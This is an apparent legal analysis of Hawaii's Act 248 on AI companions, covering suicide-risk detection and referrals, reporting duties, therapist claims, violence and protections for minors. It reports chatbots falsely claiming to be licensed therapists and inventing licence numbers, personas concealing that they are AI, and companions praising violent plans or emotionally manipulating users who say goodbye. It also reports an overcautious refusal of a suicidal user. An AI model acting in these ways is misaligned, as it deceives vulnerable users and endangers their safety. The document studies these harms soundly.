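A user who has a plan and the means to carry it out needs a more urgent response than one with passing thoughts of death. Current models don't reliably make that distinction. Their *DistressBench* scores barely changed with the stage of the crisis, from 70.0% for users who were planning to 71.9% for users already acting on their thoughts. The protocol should therefore specify when the chatbot tells a user to call 911 or go to an emergency room and suggests that someone stay with them, rather than leaving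 that decision to the model.

Act 248 doesn't require operators to have staff read these conversations, alert parents or call the police. An operator that offers human help needs trained people available at all hours and a way to handle false alarms. It also has to make clear when a person takes over from the companion. An operator without such staff should not let its companion imply that a person is monitoring the conversation.

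### Can automatic referrals drive people away?

Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, a disability organization, supported the bill's intent but asked legislators to ensure that safety protocols "do not inadvertently block disability-related or mental health-related support". It was especially concerned about users in crisis seeking accessible information. It also asked that future rulemaking include people with disabilities, but the final Act does not require this.

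A user who mentions suicide and gets only a phone number in reply may decide not to mention it again. The state's Office of Wellness and Resilience told legislators about a warning from the American Psychological Association that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people and other vulnerable users. In one response that Cantor and colleagues recorded, a model told a user with suicidal thoughts, "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with requests related to self-harm", before pointing to an outside organization. That reply sounds like a rejection, even though it might count as a referral under Act 248.

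There is little direct evidence that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. Rein and colleagues write that they do, but they cite earlier work and did not test the claim themselves. None of the three main studies followed real people to see whether they called a hotline, kept talking or gave up.

The clinicians who wrote the *DistressBench* criteria evidently did not object to referrals themselves, since at least 713 of the 718 conversations had a criterion for directing the user to help. The drafting template encouraged this by including a slot for such a criterion, but the clinicians could delete any that did not fit. They also wanted models to show compassion and calm the user, which a hotline number alone does not do.

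Act 248 requires a referral but does not require the companion to refuse the rest of the request. If a suicidal user asks for a counselor with a wheelchair-accessible office, the companion can help search and give the 988 number in the same reply.

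## Measuring suicide risk and reporting to the state

Act 248 requires an operator to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm", for adults as well as minors. The act doesn't define "evidence-based", name an approved method or set a minimum accuracy. From 2028, operators must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

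The duty to measure suicide risk has no "reasonable measures" qualifier, so an operator can't excuse having no method. But an operator doesn't violate the duty by missing a suicidal user if its method was based on evidence.

### What the Act means by measuring

"Measuring" could mean assessing each user or estimating how common suicidal thoughts are across a service. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* uses almost the same phrase in its section on annual reports. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of that bill would have made operators report how often suicidal ideation came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised it. So in California, the phrase may have been about statistics.

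Hawaii's version is in the list of safety duties, directly after the crisis protocol. That placement favors reading it as a duty to assess individual users. The words "and the risk of self-harm", which were not in the last House draft, also favor that reading. An operator that assesses users individually can also produce totals, which would satisfy both readings.

How much evidence a method needs is less clear. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson knew of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict self-harm outside clinical settings. If the Act required a method that met those standards, no operator could comply. A more workable reading is that the method must rest on published research and that the operator must have tested it on conversations like those of its users.

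Some companies may read the phrase more loosely. Anthropic, whose Claude is a general-purpose assistant, has published a suicide and self-harm protocol. Its "Evidence-based Methods" section cites in-house expertise, outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and industry best practices, but no screening tool or accuracy figure. A separate Anthropic post reports how well its models respond in tests, but not how often its detector is right. A companion operator would have a stronger defense if it could show its own detector's accuracy.

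### Two screening tools

The obvious candidates for an evidence-based method are the questionnaires that hospitals use. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which the US National Institute of Mental Health developed, has four yes-or-no questions. As *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* describes them, they ask whether the patient has:

- wished to die in the past few weeks;
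- felt in the past few weeks that they would be better off dead;
- thought about killing themselves in the past week;
- ever attempted suicide.

One "yes" makes the result positive and leads to a fifth question, about current suicidal thoughts. Nurses without psychiatric training can give the test, according to *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*.

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) does more to separate passing thoughts from plans. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* describes a short version, in which patients first answer whether, in the past month, they have wished to be dead or had thoughts of killing themselves. Those who report thoughts of killing themselves then answer questions about method, intention and a worked-out plan. All patients answer a question about past attempts or preparations.

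The answers place the patient on a scale from 1, a wish to be dead, to 5, an intention to act with a specific plan. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms* treats a score of 4 or more as high risk. The full C-SSRS also records self-injury without suicidal intent, according to *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*. The ASQ has no question about such self-injury, so an operator that uses only the ASQ might not be measuring "the risk of self-harm".

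Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom such a tool identifies, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly clears. The ASQ's figures come from *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* and, for adults, *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*. The C-SSRS figures come from *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties*.

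| Tool and patients | What it had to identify | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ, young emergency patients | Significant suicidal thoughts now | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| ASQ, adult hospital patients | Suicide risk now | 100% | 89% |
| ASQ, 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 | A later emergency visit related to suicide | 77% | 85% |
| ASQ, same hospital, screening every patient | A later emergency visit related to suicide | 67% | 84% |
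| C-SSRS, Korean version | Suicide attempts | 58.6% | 79.6% |

The ASQ is much better at finding people who have suicidal thoughts now than at predicting who will later need emergency care. Act 248 requires both, since it covers future "risk" as well as current "suicidal ideation." Operators should not promise the state or their users that they can reliably predict self-harm.

### What a chat log leaves out

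Those accuracy figures apply when somebody asks the questions and the patient answers them. A chat log contains only what the user chose to mention. If a user never mentions a past suicide attempt, the operator can't tell from the log whether the user never made one or didn't disclose it. Under the ASQ's rules, failing to answer a question counts as a positive result. An operator that applied this rule to chat logs would flag nearly every user. If it treated silence as "no" instead, it would be using a different test from the one researchers validated.

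Unlike hospital staff, a companion app usually can't follow up a positive result with a fuller assessment. The results may not carry over to other groups of people either. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* notes that nobody had validated the ASQ in American Indian and Alaska Native populations.

A companion could ask the questions itself. Patients already complete the ASQ on paper and the C-SSRS as a self-report form, so moving the questions to a screen is a smaller change than guessing the answers from old messages. But asking everyone would be intrusive, and the C-SSRS typically takes about five minutes, according to *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors*. A better design would use automatic detection to decide which users to ask. The operator would still need to test this, because people may answer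 a companion differently from a nurse or a form.

### Detecting risk in ordinary messages

Researchers have built many systems that look for suicidal thoughts in text. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* reviewed 25 studies and found strong results, including outside clinics. But high accuracy on social media posts is weak evidence that a system will work well in a live service. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) found that most evaluations don't report sensitivity and specificity at thresholds that would matter to a clinician.

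The most useful evidence for operators comes from real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review each conversation four times, and flagged it if at least three reviews found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians who didn't see the flags checked 600 random conversations and found such signs in six. The model had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%.

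Six cases are too few to establish that the method rarely misses anyone. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The classifier that ran during conversations did less well than the review model, which was an auditing tool. In a larger sample of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the classifier had missed. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger, and the classifier didn't trigger when the user later wrote only in the code. Hanson describes a simpler failure, in which a chatbot treated "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

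Language can also affect how well a detector works. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared a model trained on Arabic calls with one trained on English machine translations of the same calls. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised six false alarms among 42 other calls. The Arabic model found 12 and raised three false alarms. With so few calls, the difference could be due to chance, but a detector tested in standard English still may not work for users who write in Ilocano or Hawaiian Pidgin.

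Tests with simulated users, such as VERA-MH, evaluate the chatbot and don't measure any real user's suicide risk. An operator can use them to support its method for measuring that risk, but not as a substitute for it.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in age prediction, because suicidal planning is much rarer than being under 18. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, which appears to be the latest rate OpenAI has published. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. If that rate still held, at least 1.35 million people a week were having such conversations.

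Suppose a companion has 100,000 weekly users and the same 0.15%, or 150 people, show signs of suicidal planning. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 135 of them and miss 15. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people, so only 12% of its 1,134 alerts would be correct.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 100 and make 57% of alerts correct. If 1% of users were at risk instead of 0.15%, 48% of the original detector's alerts would be correct. That is close to the result for Ash, where 1% of the sampled conversations contained real signs and six of the 11 flags were correct. *Urdu-Language Translation and Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Tool* tested an Urdu version of the ASQ on patients, 23% of whom clinicians judged to be at risk. Its specificity was only 73.9%, but 52% of positive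 results were correct.

A companion's true rate could be higher or lower than ChatGPT's, because people use the two for different things. OpenAI's figure is also an estimate from imperfect detection, and the company warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result significantly. An operator should have clinicians check a random sample of its own conversations, including ones the detector didn't flag, to find both false alarms and people the detector missed.

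### What to do with an uncertain alert

An alert that is right 12% of the time is good enough for offering a crisis line. Users can ignore a 988 button they don't need, but someone who needs it may not get another prompt. Many alerts counted as false would also reach people who could use help, such as a user with suicidal thoughts but no plan. Anthropic's crisis banner is meant to appear even when a user is worried about someone else or is discussing fiction about suicide.

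The same alert is far too weak to justify calling the police or telling a relative. If the operator in the example did either automatically, it would act wrongly about 1,000 times a week. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more careful process, in which an adult user can choose someone for ChatGPT to notify and trained staff review the case before any message goes out. The message doesn't include the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish reviews in under an hour.

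Human review prevents many mistaken notifications, but it lets strangers read private conversations, most of them from people who weren't planning suicide. The detector also creates a record that labels each of those people as possibly suicidal. Hanson notes that health privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences.

Act 248 has no such restriction. The bill's February draft would have required extra security for minors' "sensitive data", including data that reveals or infers a mental or emotional state, and would have banned using minors' personal data for targeted advertising, but the final Act contains neither rule. Unless another law applies, an operator may keep its users' risk scores indefinitely. It would do better to delete individual alerts once they are no longer needed, keep anonymous totals for the state, and limit access to the sample that clinicians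 use to check the detector.

### The annual report

The reporting duty begins on January 1, 2028. The report goes to the Behavioral Health Administration, part of Hawaii's Department of Health, and must contain:

1. the number of times the operator issued a referral to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year;
2. its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" user prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm;
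3. its protocols to prohibit responses that promote suicidal ideation, suicidal actions or self-harm.

The first report will therefore cover 2027, and operators need to start counting on January 1 of that year. The Act doesn't set a due date within 2028, so operators should have their figures ready in early January 2028.

The word "remove" is puzzling, because the Act doesn't require operators to delete users' messages about suicide. An operator that doesn't delete them can say so in its report. The third item is clearer than in the last House draft, which referred to prohibiting any response "about suicidal ideation". That wording could have encouraged operators to make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all.

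The report may include "only the information listed" and no identifiers or personal information about users. An operator can safely report totals, but if it illustrates its protocols with sample messages, it should use made-up ones. Unlike California's law, the Act doesn't require the state to publish the data.

According to its report to the Hawaii State Legislature, the conference committee chose the Behavioral Health Administration instead of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs. The reports will therefore go to officials who know about suicide prevention, but not directly to the Office of Consumer Protection, which is part of the commerce department. The Act doesn't require the two departments to share them.

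As of early December 2026, the health department doesn't appear to have issued a form, a deadline or rules for counting. The State Council on Mental Health's *2026 Legislation Summary as of May 1, 2026* (2026) mentions the report but gives no instructions. In September, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that of the 12 states with such laws, only Colorado had proposed rules to explain its own. Act 248 doesn't direct the department to write rules.

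### Counting the referrals

Without a counting rule, two operators could report very different numbers for the same events. Suppose that during 2027 a companion refers 1,000 people to a crisis line, 1% of whom are in Hawaii. Each person has three conversations that include a referral, and the companion repeats the referral in four messages per conversation.

| What the operator counts | All users | Hawaii users only |
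|---|---|---|
| Messages with a referral | 12,000 | 120 |
| Conversations with a referral | 3,000 | 30 |
| People who received a referral | 1,000 | 10 |

The phrase "the number of times an operator has issued" a referral refers to events, so counting the people referred is the hardest choice to defend. Counting each message that contains a referral is the most literal reading, but a 988 button that stays on the screen could then count as one referral or as a new one with every reply. Counting the conversations that include a referral avoids that problem and would make operators easier to compare.

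The Act also doesn't limit the count to users in Hawaii, so read literally, it covers every referral the operator issues anywhere. A state health agency would learn more about its own residents from a Hawaii-only count. An operator could record the time of each referral, the conversation it occurred in and the user's approximate region, without storing the messages, and ask the department which total to report.

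The log needs to include referrals that the companion writes in its replies as well as banners that a detector triggers. The classifier missed 80 Ash conversations, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. An operator that counted only its classifier's alerts would have left out all 77.

### What a high count means

An operator can count exactly how many referrals it issued, however many people its systems missed, but it is difficult to draw conclusions about users from that number. Hanson argues that operators will struggle to report accurately because their systems miss people with passive suicidal thoughts, which is only partly right for Act 248.

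If every alert in the earlier example produces one referral, the companion issues 1,134 referrals a week, or about 59,000 a year. Each row below changes one thing about that example.

| Change | Referrals per week | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,134 | |
| Twice as many users | 2,267 | +100% |
| Twice the share of users planning suicide | 1,267 | +12% |
| Specificity falls from 99% to 98% | 2,132 | +88% |
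| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% | 1,066 | −6% |

Loosening the detector slightly raises the count by 88%, far more than a doubling of suicidal planning does, so an official who saw that rise couldn't tell whether users were in more distress. If the detector starts to miss more than half of the people at risk, the count falls by only 6%, which would give the official no reason to suspect a serious failure.

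To interpret the count, the department would need to know how many users the companion has and how accurate its detector is. The Act doesn't list either figure, and the word "only" seems to bar operators from adding them as separate items. But an operator must report its protocol for detecting suicidal prompts, and it can describe its detection threshold, test results and counting method there.

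## Preventing claims to be a therapist and encouragement of violence

Act 248 forbids an operator to "cause or program" a companion to make any statement indicating that it "is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care". It also requires reasonable measures against outputs that encourage a user to seriously injure someone else. Both safety duties apply regardless of the user's age.

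### What the therapist rule forbids

The first duty is narrower in some respects, and broader in others, than a ban on posing as a therapist, which is how people often summarize it. The state's Office of Wellness and Resilience, for example, described it as a restriction on "misrepresenting AI as mental health providers" in testimony filed with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's.

The rule restricts only claims. A companion can listen to a user describe a panic attack and suggest a breathing exercise, as long as it doesn't indicate that it is designed to provide professional care. The rule covers only mental and behavioral health, so a companion that claims to be a heart surgeon doesn't violate it, although the claim could still break Hawaii's general ban on deceptive practices. The similar rule in Colorado's companion law also covers other health care providers, dietitians and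 attorneys, according to Tobey and colleagues.

The phrase "designed to provide" gives operators a possible defense. An operator could argue that "I'm a licensed psychologist" is a claim about the speaker and doesn't indicate what the software is designed to do. I doubt a court would accept this, because the most blatant lies would then carry the least legal risk. A user who believes the claim will naturally conclude that the service offers professional care, and "indicates" is broad enough to cover that.

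The drafting history also counts against this defense. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD2* (2026) covered only statements that the operator "knowingly or intentionally" caused and that "explicitly" indicated a professional purpose. The legislature later dropped both limits.

| Version | Operator had to act "knowingly or intentionally" | Statement had to indicate it "explicitly" | Extra rule for known minors |
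|---|---|---|---|
| House consumer protection draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| House judiciary draft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Act 248 | No | No | No |

The Office of Consumer Protection had asked for the first deletion but not the second. The conference committee removed "explicitly" in its draft, and its report to the legislature doesn't mention the change. A court would normally assume that the legislature intended the change, as with the switch from "or" to "and" in the definition of an operator.

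The extra rule for minors required reasonable measures to prevent anything that would reasonably lead a minor to believe that the service was providing "professional mental health, medical, or therapeutic services". Act 248 lacks that rule, so its therapist rule doesn't cover a companion that poses as a child's pediatrician.

### Chatbots that have claimed to be clinicians

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the unlicensed practice of medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

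The investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether Emilie could assess the need for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number. By mid-April, the character had had about 45,500 interactions with users.

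Character.AI argues in its defense that user-made characters are fictional. It points to disclaimers in the chat that users should treat everything as fiction and not rely on characters for professional advice, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Pennsylvania is seeking an injunction, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Earlier, in June 2025, almost two dozen consumer and digital rights groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate therapy-themed bots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Slashdot's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior', Digital Rights Organizations Say* quotes a report that the bots claimed to have credentials and to keep conversations confidential. One Character.AI bot labeled "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" had 46 million messages, according to Gadget Review's *Meta and Character.AI Face FTC Heat Over Fake Therapy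 Chatbots*. (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy.)

Figures on how often companions make these claims are rough. A journalist who tried therapy bots on Meta's AI Studio told the technology podcast network TWiT that "probably 99%" claimed to be real therapists, but this was an informal estimate from someone who had gone looking for such bots. Smith (2026), in *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania’s Character.AI lawsuit a ‘practical’ first step*, reported that a local news editor tried a user-created "Medical professional" on Character.AI four days after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, and the bot claimed to be a "trained, licensed mental health professional".

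A false credential matters more if people rely on it and the advice is poor. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a national survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (2025) found that commercial therapy bots answered only about half of the test questions appropriately, although the sample was small. The only bot from a dedicated therapy platform had the lowest score, around 40%.

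Some bots may also turn users against real clinicians. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of five therapy characters on Character.AI. Several of them encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals.

At least eight states have separate laws on mental health chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues.

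### Applying the rule to four products

When a user creates a character called "Psychologist" on a companion platform, the user chooses the name, but the platform publishes it and the platform's model writes the character's replies. Emilie was also created by a user, according to the law firm Dechert. Emilie's description, as quoted in the complaint, contains no license number, so the model may well have invented one.

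Act 248 has no exception for a therapist claim that comes with a disclaimer, so adding one would help a platform less than it might expect. The drafters knew how to write such an exception. According to the Hawaii Legislature's text, the last House draft let a companion seem human to a minor if a clear disclosure appeared at the same time. Context still affects what a statement indicates. A user wouldn't expect treatment from a psychiatrist character in a vampire comedy, but a user who describes real symptoms and is given a license number might.

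The case is easier if a companion answers a sincere question with "Yes, I'm a licensed therapist." That statement indicates professional care, so the only real issue is whether the operator caused the companion to make it.

The rule is harder to apply to a wellness app advertised as therapeutic, because it covers statements by the companion, not advertisements for the companion. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), a consumer health publication, found that some chatbots in a 2025 review claimed to offer a "free personal AI therapist" or "clinical-grade mental health support". Those words probably violate the rule if the companion uses them in its welcome message, but probably don't if they appear only on the company's website. The advertisement could still be deceptive under Hawaii's general statute. Cooley notes that federal regulators look at advertising when they decide whether software is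 a medical device.

The rule is hardest to defend when the claim is true. Suppose a company tests a therapy chatbot in a good clinical trial and psychologists supervise its use. If the product is an AI companion, it still can't indicate that it is designed to provide professional care, because the Act has no exception for accurate statements. An untested companion could legally hold the same conversations if it made no such claim. The problem is mostly hypothetical for now, since the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot as of early February 2026, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. A company with such a product could make the claim on its website instead, or let the clinicians who recommend the product make it.

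### When an operator "causes" a statement

An operator clearly "programs" a claim to be a therapist if it instructs the model to say it is a counselor. "Cause" must cover more than that. Because the legislature removed the intent requirement, an operator can cause a statement it never wanted, which leaves open whether it causes everything its model says.

The neighboring rules suggest that it doesn't. The operator must take "reasonable measures to prevent" violent outputs, but must "not allow" outputs that discourage a known minor from leaving. The legislature could have used "not allow" for therapist claims too, and a court would normally give the different verbs different meanings.

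The most sensible reading is that an operator causes a statement if it was a predictable result of the operator's choices, such as the persona it wrote or the characters it promoted. A single strange reply from a well-tested companion would not count, but it would be much harder to excuse if the operator had received complaints about it and changed nothing.

An operator can foresee that a companion given a professional persona may not acknowledge being an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with questions about the source and limits of their expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% of answers when they had no persona, but in only 36.2% when told to act as one of four human professionals. The rate was lowest for the neurosurgeon persona, at 24.0%, and some models described medical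 school and surgical residencies.

Diep didn't test a therapist persona, and failing to mention being AI isn't the same as claiming a license. The prompts also gave the models human careers, which encouraged them not to mention being AI. But companion operators write similar prompts, so the results are still relevant to them.

A simple instruction can partly fix this problem. In the same study's second experiment, the neurosurgeon persona acknowledged being AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Since a third of answers still lacked the acknowledgment, an operator shouldn't rely on an instruction alone. It could also reject clinical titles for user-created characters and check replies for license numbers and claims of clinical training before users see them.

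This rule doesn't mention users, so it appears to protect even people who chat without an account. The violence rule refers to "the user", so it may not protect them.

### Encouraging serious violence

Act 248 borrows its definition of "serious bodily injury" from the penal code. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. General Provisions Relating to Offenses Against the Person*, an injury qualifies if it:

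- creates a substantial risk of death;
- causes serious, permanent disfigurement; or
- causes a protracted loss or impairment of the function of any part of the body or organ.

The code puts bone fractures, serious concussions and second-degree burns in a lesser category, "substantial bodily injury". The rule therefore covers a companion that urges a user to stab a classmate, but it may not cover one that urges the user to break the classmate's finger. The categories can overlap, and a Hawaii appeals court has held that broken facial and jaw bones from a blow with a golf club were enough to prove serious bodily injury.

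Operators should prevent encouragement of any real assault rather than design their filters around this distinction, because nobody can tell in advance whether a punch will bruise someone or kill them.

The duty concerns the companion's output, so the state wouldn't have to show that the user hurt anyone. But the Act requires only reasonable measures, so one reply that encourages violence doesn't prove a violation. That flexibility matters for self-defense, because a companion that tells someone to fight off an attacker is literally encouraging force, yet a sensible operator would not try to block all such advice.

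The conference committee added this duty. Its report says the new language was meant to "clarify" the bill, but the last House draft had no rule on violence toward others. The Act's findings mention encouragement of self-harm but do not mention encouragement of assault.

Two cases show why legislators might want the rule. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion on the app Replika about his plan, and it had called the plan "very wise". In a 2024 lawsuit, a Texas family alleged that when their 17-year-old complained about limits on screen time, a Character.AI chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

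General-purpose assistants have faced similar accusations. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusions, cites an August 2025 Wall Street Journal report on a murder-suicide in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had affirmed his paranoid beliefs about her. In October 2026, a woman injured in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in the crime (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

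These cases don't prove that a chatbot caused an attack. Chail, for instance, was psychotic. Whether Hawaii's rule covers a chatbot's response depends heavily on the meaning of "encourage". Praising a plan to kill someone clearly counts. Agreeing with a user that a parent is plotting against them is more dangerous than it looks, but the rule may not cover it because it doesn't urge the user to act. Giving factual information about weapons may also fall outside the rule, unless the context makes it support for an attack.

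### Reasonable measures against violent outputs

Companies already have some relevant safeguards. Google told legislators that its Gemini assistant for users under 18 has guardrails to help prevent harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. Hawaii's duty also covers adults, so protecting only teens isn't enough. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users plan to harm others, it sends the conversations to human reviewers, who may ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, contact the police.

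Act 248 doesn't require that second kind of measure. It regulates what the companion says, so an operator has no duty under it to detect a user's threat or warn the intended victim. Some other states' laws require protocols for users who mention violence against others, according to Tobey and colleagues. Pennsylvania's governor has proposed requiring companies to detect when children mention violence, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*.

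Detecting when a user raises violence still helps to meet Hawaii's duty, because that is when a companion is most likely to endorse it. Role-play needs particular care. A character can urge a fictional knight to kill a dragon, or even a rival knight, without encouraging the user to hurt anyone. If the user then names a real person, a real place or a weapon they own, the companion should leave the story and stop playing a character who approves.

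Operators should test their safeguards against encouraging violence with simulated users who are angry at a parent, jealous of a partner or convinced that a neighbor is spying on them. They should run the tests over long conversations and repeat them whenever the model or a persona changes. Under Colorado's proposed rules, which interpret "reasonable measures" in that state's law on minors, it would matter whether a company tested and monitored its safeguards, fixed the problems it found and documented the work. Hawaii's courts don't have to follow those rules, but if a violent reply got through, an operator with such records could show what it had done to prevent one.

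## Restricting what companions do with known minors

Besides the notice rules, Act 248 gives operators four duties toward known minors. They must not use unpredictable rewards to keep a minor engaged or allow the companion to discourage a minor from leaving. They must also take reasonable measures against three kinds of sexual output and provide tools for managing screen time and account settings.

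These duties don't cover some of parents' main worries. The conference committee deleted the House's limits on romance, claims of sentience and emotional dependency, so a companion may still tell a user known to be 15 that it loves them.

### How many minors use companions

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions vary widely, mainly because surveys ask about different things. The newest comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). These users reported more loneliness than other respondents, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI affected their social lives.

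In October, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reported a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that four out of five teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. Neither result shows how many minors have a companion, because both count chatbot use in general.

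Surveys that ask about specific uses get much lower figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025, 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Imua Alliance gave legislators Common Sense Media's 2025 figure of 72% for teenagers' use of AI companions, but Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that the definition of a companion included ChatGPT and Claude. Only 9% of respondents used one as a friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious conversation, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by CSBA, California's school boards association. The limits on romance that the legislature removed would therefore have affected a minority of teenagers, though still a large number.

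### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

The first duty forbids giving a known minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with the intent to encourage increased engagement", a practice psychologists call variable reinforcement.

Suppose a companion gives a teenager a pack of coins after every tenth message. The teenager knows when the next pack is due and can stop when it arrives. Now suppose the companion works like a slot machine, and each message has a 10% chance of producing a pack. The average reward is the same, but any message could produce a pack. There is about a 12% chance that 20 messages in a row would produce nothing (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). In laboratory experiments, animals trained with unpredictable rewards kept trying for longer after the rewards stopped.

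Companion apps use such features. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps in November 2025. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. All three also had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a character and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Linky also had slot-machine games and let users spend its currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others.

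Most of these features are probably legal under Act 248, because the user can predict the reward. The table assumes that the operator intends each feature to increase use.

| Feature | Can the minor predict the reward? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins for the first visit each day | Yes | Allowed |
| Badge for a seven-day streak | Yes | Allowed |
| New level at a displayed number of points | Yes | Allowed |
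| New level with no explanation | No | Probably forbidden |
| Surprise gift during a conversation | No | Forbidden |
| Random card draw | The minor chooses when to draw, but not the prize | Arguable |

Whether the Act covers the card draw is arguable, because the Act refers to unpredictable *intervals*, not unpredictable prizes. An operator could say that every draw produces a card as soon as the user asks for one. But if only one card in 20 is worth having, the valuable cards arrive at unpredictable intervals, so an enforcer would have the better argument, particularly if the app advertises the rare cards.

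In testimony filed with that of the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, Google told legislators that the bill "bans 'gamification' techniques" in which chatbots give points or similar rewards to encourage use. That description is broader than the rule's wording supports, because streaks reward use in this way and remain legal. They can also pressure a child, who may open the app every night to avoid losing a 90-day record.

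The state also has to prove intent, which none of the other three duties requires. Internal plans and experiments would be the obvious evidence. If a company compared fixed and random rewards and kept the version that produced longer sessions, it would have trouble claiming another purpose.

There is little direct evidence on how much this rule will help. Rauh and colleagues recorded which features the apps had but did not measure how those features affected users.

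### Outputs that discourage leaving

The second duty requires the operator to "not allow the AI companion to generate outputs to discourage disengagement". It is the strictest of the four because it doesn't depend on intent or on whether the operator took reasonable measures.

It is also the duty with the best evidence behind it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and coded them for emotional manipulation.

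| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. With all six apps included, the rate is about 31%.

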